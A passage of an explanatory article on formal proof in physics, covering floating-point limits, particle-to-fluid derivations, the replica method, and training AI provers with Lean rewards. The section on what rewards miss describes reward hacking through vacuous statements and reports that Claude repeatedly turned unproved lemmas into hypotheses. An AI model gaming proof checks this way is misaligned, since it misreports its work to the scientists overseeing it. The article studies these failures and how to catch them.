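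LeanBET is a version of BETSI written in Lean. Ugwuanyi and colleagues proved that the straight-line formula follows from the theory, that each fitted line has the smallest possible squared error, and that the final choice satisfies the rules. They also proved that the program tries every run of at least two points, which ordinary testing could not have shown.

All these proofs are about real numbers, which have infinitely many digits, but a computer uses floating-point numbers, which keep about 16. Each function in LeanBET is written once for an unspecified type of number. Lean fills in real numbers for the proofs and floating-point numbers for the calculation, so both versions use the same formulas, though their results can differ. In floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly greater than 0.3, so a test of whether a value exceeds a threshold can come out wrong. Ugwuanyi and colleagues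 argue that this hardly matters for adsorption data, where experimental noise is far larger than rounding error.

In other calculations it matters a great deal. A straight-line fit needs the spread of the x values, for which statistics textbooks give two formulas:

Σ(x − m)² = Σx² − km²,

where m is the mean of k values. For real numbers they are equal, so a theorem proved for one holds for the other. Take x = 100,000,000, 100,000,001 and 100,000,002. The first formula gives 2, which is correct. In the second, both terms are about 3 × 10¹⁶, and standard floating-point numbers of that size are all multiples of 4. The difference can come out as 0 or 4 but never as 2. LeanBET uses the first formula, but its proofs would not have ruled out the second.

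Tools exist for this problem too. The Flocq library lets users prove theorems directly about floating-point operations, Gappa certifies bounds on rounding errors, and CoqInterval and LeanCert use interval arithmetic. LeanBET uses none of them. Its forerunner, *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* (2025), applies the same design to molecular energies and describes the results and the entire process as "provably correct". That description is too strong, because its proofs, like LeanBET's, are about real numbers.

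Only a comparison with BETSI exposed a difference in an early version of LeanBET, which joined neighbouring data points with straight lines where BETSI uses smooth curves. Both choices satisfied every theorem. LeanBET now agrees with BETSI to the last digits on 18 of 19 data sets. On the other, for a material called UiO-66, the areas differ by 0.03 per cent, and Ugwuanyi and colleagues could not find out why.

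Programs that use random numbers need another kind of guarantee. Monte Carlo methods estimate an average from random samples, and any single estimate may be far off. *Formal verification of higher-order probabilistic programs* (2018) proves a bound on the chance of this, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples. A standard bound of this type is

chance of an error of at least ε ≤ s²/(nε²),

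where s is the standard deviation of one sample. With s = 1 and a million samples, the chance of an error of 0.01 or more is at most 1 per cent. Krippendorf and colleagues mention a similar proof in Isabelle. Such theorems assume truly random, independent samples, whereas most programs generate theirs with a deterministic formula.

### From colliding particles to fluids

Engineers calculate airflow with equations that treat air as a continuous substance, although it consists of molecules. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a proof that such equations follow from the motion of atoms. In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) gave one for a dilute gas of hard spheres. Yu Deng received a Fields Medal in 2026 for work that includes this proof (Kenig, 2026, *On particles and waves*).

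Their gas consists of N tiny balls of diameter ε in a box whose opposite faces are joined. The balls move in straight lines and bounce off each other without losing energy. The proof has two stages, and the first leads to the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many particles there are at each position and velocity. In this stage N goes to infinity and ε to zero while the collision rate

α = Nε²

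stays fixed. In the second stage α goes to infinity, so that collisions become very frequent and the gas behaves like a fluid. Mathematicians had largely completed the second stage before.

The first stage is hard because the Boltzmann equation treats two particles that are about to collide as independent. Deng and colleagues assume independence at the start, but collisions destroy it. If two particles collide and later meet again, perhaps after hitting others in between, their velocities are already related. In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that these correlations do not matter for a very short time, a fraction of the average time between a particle's collisions. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives that average as about a billionth of a second for a gas at room temperature and atmospheric pressure. A derivation of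 the fluid equations must cover many collisions per particle.

Deng and colleagues divided time into short layers and drew each possible history of collisions as a graph, in which repeated encounters appear as closed loops. Each extra loop multiplies the number of possible graphs by at most a power of |log ε|, but it also multiplies the history's probability by ε^γ, where γ is a small positive number. As ε shrinks, ε^γ falls faster than any power of the logarithm grows, so the histories with loops become negligible even when added together. To find these small factors, they used a long sequence of algorithms for cutting up the graphs. They needed another algorithm for the box, because particles in it can meet any number of times, whereas in open space they eventually fly apart.

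The result has the parts that the pendulum claim needed: an error, a range and a time limit. The difference between the particle system and the Boltzmann equation is at most ε^θ for some fixed positive θ, provided that

α · A · t ≪ (log |log ε|)^½.

Here t is the length of time, A limits how large and steep the density may be, each factor counts as at least 1, and ≪ means "much smaller than".

This condition is so restrictive that ordinary air does not meet it. For a box one metre wide and molecules about 10⁻¹⁰ metres in diameter, ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and the right side is about 1.8, while α for ordinary air is in the millions. For the right side to reach even 10, ε would have to be about 1 divided by a number with 10⁴³ digits. The theorem therefore proves the fluid equations correct in the limit, but it gives no error bound for a real cubic metre of air. Deng and colleagues write that their methods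 would be hard to extend to a wider range.

The order of the limits also matters. In the simplest version, ε goes to zero first and then α goes to infinity, which keeps the gas dilute. Water is not dilute, and Bodineau and colleagues describe the direct derivation for dense fluids as far from understood. The proof also requires smooth solutions of the fluid equations, which rules out shock waves. It assumes that particles interact only on contact, whereas real molecules attract each other at a distance.

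Engineers use the fluid equations despite this, and test them in wind tunnels and pipes. Contributors to Physlib could start from these equations too.

### The replica method

Physicists use some approximations without proof. Quantum electrodynamics predicts the electron's magnetic moment to about one part in a trillion, but no theorem bounds the error from stopping its series after a few terms, and most physicists expect the full series to diverge. The replica method, from the theory of disordered materials, is a clearer example because mathematicians later proved some of its results.

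The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model describes N magnetic atoms that each point up or down. Every pair has a random preference for pointing the same way or opposite ways, and no arrangement can satisfy all pairs. The thermal properties follow from a sum Z over all 2^N arrangements, each with a weight that depends on its energy and the temperature. Physicists want the average of log Z over the random preferences, which is hard to calculate. The average of Z², Z³ or any other whole power is much easier, because Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the same material. The method therefore uses the identity

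log Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

This identity is true. The doubtful step is taking a formula for the average of Zⁿ, calculated for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and using it for n close to zero. Values at whole numbers do not determine a function between them. For example, adding sin(πn) to the formula changes none of those values but changes the limit by π. Physicists also let N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the identity requires the opposite order.

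The first attempt assumed that all replicas are alike. At low temperatures it gave a negative entropy, which is impossible because the entropy here is the logarithm of a count of arrangements. In 1979 Giorgio Parisi found a more complicated solution in which the replicas fall into groups within groups. It removed the negative entropy, and its lowest energy, about −0.763 per atom in the usual units, agreed with computer simulations. Physicists test most unproved methods this way, by looking for impossible consequences and comparing the results with simulations or experiments. Such tests can refute a formula more easily than confirm it. According to *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (2024), Parisi thought the correct solution might still be different, and wrote, "It was difficult to conclude in a definite way."

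Mathematicians settled the question without letting n go to zero. Francesco Guerra gradually changed a simpler system into the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and showed that a certain quantity could change in only one direction as he did so. This proved that the average of log Z per atom cannot exceed Parisi's value when N is large. Michel Talagrand then proved, in a 2006 paper, that it cannot be smaller either. Dmitry Panchenko later gave a proof that *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* (2025) calls more conceptual, and that derives the grouping Parisi had assumed. *Michel Talagrand and the Rigorous Theory of Mean Field Spin Glasses* (Chatterjee, 2026) tells the whole history.

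The proof confirmed the formula but did not justify the method. *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024* (2024) notes that quite a number of the theory's other fundamental predictions remain open. The exponents in the theory of jamming also come from replica calculations. Claude helped to prove that two of them add up to 1, which is a consequence of equations that physicists had obtained through those calculations.

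### Does formal proof leave out too much physics?

Krippendorf and colleagues argue that formalization would improve how physicists use approximations. Physicists rarely write down the order of the error or the range in which an approximation holds, but they would have to in a formal statement. Krippendorf and colleagues hope that formalization would also rule out approximations that fit the data but make no physical sense.

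The pendulum example supports them. The time limit on the textbook formula takes a few lines to derive, and ignoring it gives a badly wrong answer over 200 swings.

However, a rule that admits only proved approximations would have excluded much physics that later turned out to be right. Parisi's formula went unproved for more than twenty years. *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019) describes it as common for researchers to conjecture a result with the replica method and then prove it with very different techniques. In *The mean field theory of spin glasses*, Parisi (2009) writes that the unproved results were crucial in deriving the rigorous ones. Guerra and Talagrand needed to know which formula to prove. Krippendorf and colleagues themselves expect physicists to keep discussing results informally, because a formal theory may emphasize borderline cases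 and hide the physical meaning.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because stating a claim precisely does not require proving it. A physicist can write Parisi's formula in Lean, with its limit and its range of temperatures, and mark the proof as missing. The physicist can also enter the doubtful step as a hypothesis, like Douglas's physical postulates, and check the algebra that follows. But the hypothesis may be false. If someone had assumed in 1975 that all replicas are alike at every temperature, Lean would have accepted a correct derivation of a negative entropy. The contradiction would have been found only if someone had also proved that the entropy cannot be negative.

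## Can formal checks train and oversee AI systems that do science?

A proof assistant such as Lean checks proofs without human help, so developers also use it to train the models that write them. The model writes a proof, Lean accepts or rejects it, and a training program adjusts the model to make accepted proofs more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts instead of imitating correct answers.

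One common method compares several attempts at the same theorem. An accepted proof earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. For each attempt, the program then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards,

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If Lean accepts two of eight attempts, the average reward is 0.25, and each accepted proof gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each rejected one about −0.6. If Lean rejects all eight, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Training therefore depends on theorems that the model can prove some of the time.

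Informal physics has no such automatic checker. Krippendorf and colleagues point out that human experts usually have to decide whether an AI-written argument is sound, and that their feedback cannot keep up with the number of new claims.

### Training on physics proofs

In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small open model already trained to prove theorems in mathematics. They took 2,933 lemmas for training and 250 for testing from PhysLean, now part of Physlib. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write ten new conjectures for each training lemma. Of these 29,330 conjectures, 6,971 were well-formed Lean, and existing provers proved 2,608 of those. Together, the training lemmas and proved conjectures made 5,541 training statements.

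Training took about eight hours on eight graphics processors, starting with the theorems that had the shortest known proofs. The program gave no reward to any proof that contained `sorry`, its synonym `admit`, or `apply?`, a search command that can leave a proof unfinished. Without this rule, the model could have earned rewards by skipping the difficult parts.

With 16 attempts per lemma, the original model proved 85 of the test lemmas (34.0 per cent) and the trained model, PhysProver, proved 91 (36.4 per cent). Chance could explain much of this small increase. On MiniF2F, a collection of 244 mathematics problems, the score rose from 167 to 170. That gain is too small to show that physics training also helps with mathematics, though the team presents it as evidence that it does.

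The proofs show more clearly what the model learned. For one test lemma about products of quantum fields, the prompt included several earlier lemmas that could help. The original model cited lemmas that do not exist, while PhysProver used the ones in the prompt. Training the original model to copy the proofs in its training data, many of them written by people, did not teach this skill and lowered its score to 27.6 per cent. Training it on its own accepted proofs instead raised the score to 35.6 per cent.

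### Does skill in mathematics carry over to physics?

*Lean4Physics* tests whether AI provers have become too specialized in mathematics. Its benchmark contains 200 statements from university textbooks and physics competitions. The researchers turned each question into a proof problem, replacing "find the answer" with "prove that the answer is …". They then had a language model write a solution, from which they extracted the physical laws and starting conditions. One expert wrote each Lean statement, and at least two others checked it.

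The benchmark has its own library, PhysLib (a different project from Physlib), which handles units and some basic physics. The table shows the percentage of statements that each model proved in 16 attempts, first without this library in the prompt and then with it. The paper seems to swap the two totals for Qwen3-8B, so the table uses the totals implied by the model's scores at each difficulty level.

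| Model | Type | Without PhysLib | With PhysLib |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | small, mathematics | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | small, mathematics | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | small, mathematics | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | small, general | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | small, general | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o | large, general | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | large, general | 2.0 | 34.5 |
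| Gemini 2.5 Pro | large, general | 7.5 | 39.5 |

Without the library, the mathematics provers did best, but Claude and Gemini overtook them by a wide margin once they could read it. The researchers conclude that skill in proving mathematics is hard to transfer to physics. However, the provers are much smaller models, which may explain the difference. Among models of similar size, those trained on mathematics scored about twice as high as the general ones, which suggests that some of the skill transferred. The mathematics provers also solved up to three of the 34 hardest problems, while the large models solved none.

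All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Krippendorf and colleagues report that the latest general-purpose models tend to do better than specialized provers.

A newer test also suggests that libraries help. In *Benchmarking Agents for Proving Theorems in Quantum Algorithms and Quantum Information*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four models 76 theorems to prove and weighted harder theorems more heavily. GPT-5.5 scored highest, with 60.4 out of 100 on quantum algorithms and 59.6 on quantum information. All four models scored higher in both subjects when they had access to a library of checked results. The largest gain was GPT-5.5's in quantum information, from 43.7 to 59.6. But each figure comes from a single run, and the runs with and without the library also differed in other ways.

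*AxQM* is much larger, with 1,019 theorems based on a standard textbook of quantum computing. They range from one-line identities to a theorem whose reference proof needed more than 450 additional definitions and lemmas. The developers have formally proved every theorem, so all the tasks are solvable, but they keep the proofs private so that future models cannot train on them. The developers published no model scores with the benchmark.

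### What the reward misses

The PhysProver paper says that Lean's rewards let a model learn "the foundation of physics in a concrete and rigorous way". The rigour applies only to the proofs, since the filters kept any conjecture that was well formed and provable, whether or not it had any physical content.

*AxQM* gives an example of a provable statement with no physical content. A textbook asks for a proof that a particle starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance ½at² in time t. An AI system could define a function called `distanceTraveled` as ½at² and then prove that `distanceTraveled` equals ½at². Lean would accept this, and a training program would give it the full reward. A faithful version would start with a position x(t) that satisfies x″ = a, x(0) = 0 and x′(0) = 0, and derive the formula by integrating twice.

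Even benchmarks that experts have reviewed can contain such statements. In one *Lean4Physics* example, the task is to find the acceleration and starting velocity of a particle whose position is 3t² − 2t. The Lean statement includes the formula x = ½at² + v₀t as a hypothesis, so the prover only has to compare coefficients to get a = 6 and v₀ = −2.

*AxQM* reports two more serious faults in the quantum benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues. One task concerns the error f(m) of a quantum simulation split into m steps. The prover should show that a single constant K satisfies f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. The Lean statement lets K depend on m, so K = m·f(m) always works and the theorem is true of any function. The same confusion of quantifiers made the theorem about two Higgs fields false. The other task asks for a proof that phase estimation, a quantum algorithm, gives the right result. The formal version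 assumes what the algorithm's circuit does in the basic cases and never describes the circuit itself.

The incentive becomes worse when a model writes the statements as well as the proofs. Suppose it can prove a faithful statement in one attempt out of ten and an empty one every time. The average reward is then 0.1 for the faithful statement and 1 for the empty one, so training would favour the empty one. In Ilin's plasma project, Claude repeatedly turned unproved lemmas into hypotheses, which fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that proof rewards caused it. These individual cases do not show how often such training makes a model's statements less faithful.

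Developers can reduce the problem by having one system write the statements and another prove them, or by rewarding a definition only if it passes tests, such as whether it gives the correct relation between energy and momentum. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* suggests using physical principles in training too, such as conservation laws and consistent dimensions, but warns that models can learn to game rewards based on human judgement.

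None of this helps with steps that nobody has formalized, such as the choice of factorization formula in Schwartz's calculation if the formal proof assumed it.

### An order of checks

To oversee an AI system, scientists can combine formal proof with cheaper checks. Suppose an AI system extends the falling-ball calculation to include air resistance. It assumes that the air slows the ball in proportion to the square of its speed v, so the ball accelerates downwards at g − kv², where k depends on the ball and the air. It concludes that when air resistance is weak, the time to fall from a height h is

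t ≈ √(2h/g) · (1 + kh/6).

It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort, because a derivation that fails one needs no further checking until someone corrects it.

1. Check units and limits, which takes a few minutes. Since kv² is an acceleration, k has the unit 1/length. The product kh is then a pure number, as it has to be if one adds it to 1. Setting k to zero gives the familiar √(2h/g). This check would catch kh² in place of kh, but it would not catch kh/3 in place of kh/6. It is weaker in particle physics, where people often use units in which the speed of light is 1, so that lengths and times have the same unit.
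2. Repeat the algebra with a computer algebra system. The exact answer is t = arccosh(e^(kh))/√(gk), and expanding it for small k confirms the factor of 1/6. The software needs only seconds for this.
3. Compare the formula with numerical solutions of the original equation. For kh = 1, the fall takes 1.172 times as long as in a vacuum, and the formula gives 1.167. For kh = 10, the correct factor is 2.39 but the formula gives 2.67, so it should not be used for strong air resistance. This takes minutes for a falling ball, but some simulations are far more expensive. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* gives 1 to 10 seconds for a full simulation of one particle collision in a detector, and a thorough analysis may need a billion collisions or more. That is at least 30 years of work for a single processor.
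4. Prove the central steps formally. A useful theorem here would be that the factor 1 + kh/6 is wrong by less than 0.01 for every kh between 0 and 1, since numerical tests cover only selected values. The cost varies enormously, from about 25 cents and roughly an hour of a physicist's time for each of FormalScience's often unfaithful translations to 50 hours of supervision for Ilin's plasma theorem.
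5. Have an expert judge the assumptions. Air resistance is roughly proportional to the square of the speed for a bowling ball, but to the speed itself for a tiny fog droplet. For a droplet the formula would be wrong, even though the derivation passes all the earlier checks. An expert may need days to examine a whole AI-written argument, but needs much less time if only the assumptions and the formal statement remain to be checked.

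An expert should also look briefly at the assumptions before anyone starts the formal proof, because 50 hours of work on a theorem about the wrong model would be wasted.

A derivation with inconsistent units is wrong, but one that an AI system cannot prove formally may still be right. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) argues that automatic checks should avoid discarding valid solutions, which are rare in hard problems, while filtering out as many invalid ones as possible before experts review them. By that standard, a derivation that passes the first three checks but lacks a formal proof should go to an expert instead of being rejected.

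Better cost figures would help scientists decide how much to check. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a plan for automated laboratories, calls for benchmarks to report the cost of verification alongside accuracy. The quantum benchmarks already report the cost of producing proofs. Per point scored, DeepSeek V4-Pro was the cheapest model and GPT-5.5 was the fastest.

### How many errors would remain?

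*NOVA* (2026) points out that Lean produces no false positives relative to the formal specification, whereas laboratory tests and simulations can pass wrong results. But many of the results Lean accepts could still be scientifically wrong. The following calculation illustrates this with invented figures.

Suppose AI systems write 1,000 derivations and 200 of them are wrong. In 40 of the 200, the error is in the model, such as the wrong law of air resistance, and in the other 160 it is somewhere else. A perfect check of everything except the model rejects those 160. It accepts the 800 correct derivations and the 40 with a wrong model, so the share of accepted results that are wrong is

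40/840 ≈ 4.8 per cent.

Making the AI systems better at algebra would hardly change the share of accepted results that are wrong. If the 160 errors outside the model fell to 80, the check would accept 880 correct derivations and the same 40 wrong ones, and the share would fall from 4.8 to 4.3 per cent. An expert who caught half of the 40 faulty models would instead reduce it from 4.8 to 2.4 per cent.

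Real checks are not perfect either. If they missed a tenth of the 160 other errors, for example because of mistranslations, 56 of the 856 accepted results (6.5 per cent) would be wrong.

Training an AI system with a proof assistant should reduce the errors that the proof assistant can detect. Faulty scientific models and mistranslations would then make up a larger share of the remaining errors, which makes expert judgement more important.

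### What should AI-driven science have to show?

Nearly all scientists would agree that AI-generated results need checking, but it is less clear what evidence other scientists and journals should demand. Recent papers on checking such results include *The Need for Verification in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Scientific Discovery*, by Cornelio and colleagues, and *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026).

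Krippendorf and colleagues expect papers in mathematical fields to come with formal code, which would become a common first check on submitted work. Someone would still have to confirm that the code matches the paper. They also want scientists to disclose their use of AI, and to receive credit for the quality of their results and how well they understand them rather than for the number. They see the most immediate benefit in fields with long or disputed derivations, such as quantum field theory, but warn that in a subject like history, formalization could make claims look more trustworthy than they are.

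*Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, by the physicists Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, is about experimental data rather than derivations. They write that data analysis has no equivalent of Lean, because the correctness of an analysis is a matter of probability and often becomes clear only later. They therefore ask that, before anyone claims a discovery, other scientists be able to reproduce the result and confirm it independently, and that the result hold up under reasonable changes in method. They also recommend that AI agents develop their analysis on simulated data and use the real data only for the final test, so that the agents cannot adjust the method to fit chance fluctuations.

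The three physicists also argue that the amount of checking should depend on how scientists use a result. An AI tool that selects data inefficiently makes an experiment less sensitive, but a biased model in the final statistical test can produce a false discovery. The same principle could apply to derivations. A formula used only to decide what to try next needs little checking, while one that other physicists will build on should get all five checks.

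The two sets of demands are compatible, and a discovery that compares a calculated number with a measured one must meet both. For the muon's magnetic moment, even the most careful measurements would not have revealed the wrong sign in the theory.

Requiring a complete formal proof for every physics paper would be premature, because the libraries still lack most of the definitions such proofs would need. Journals could already ask authors for a list of assumptions, a statement of how they used AI, and the scripts for their algebraic and numerical checks. AI systems can prepare much of this material in minutes, and having it would let referees spend more time on the physics.
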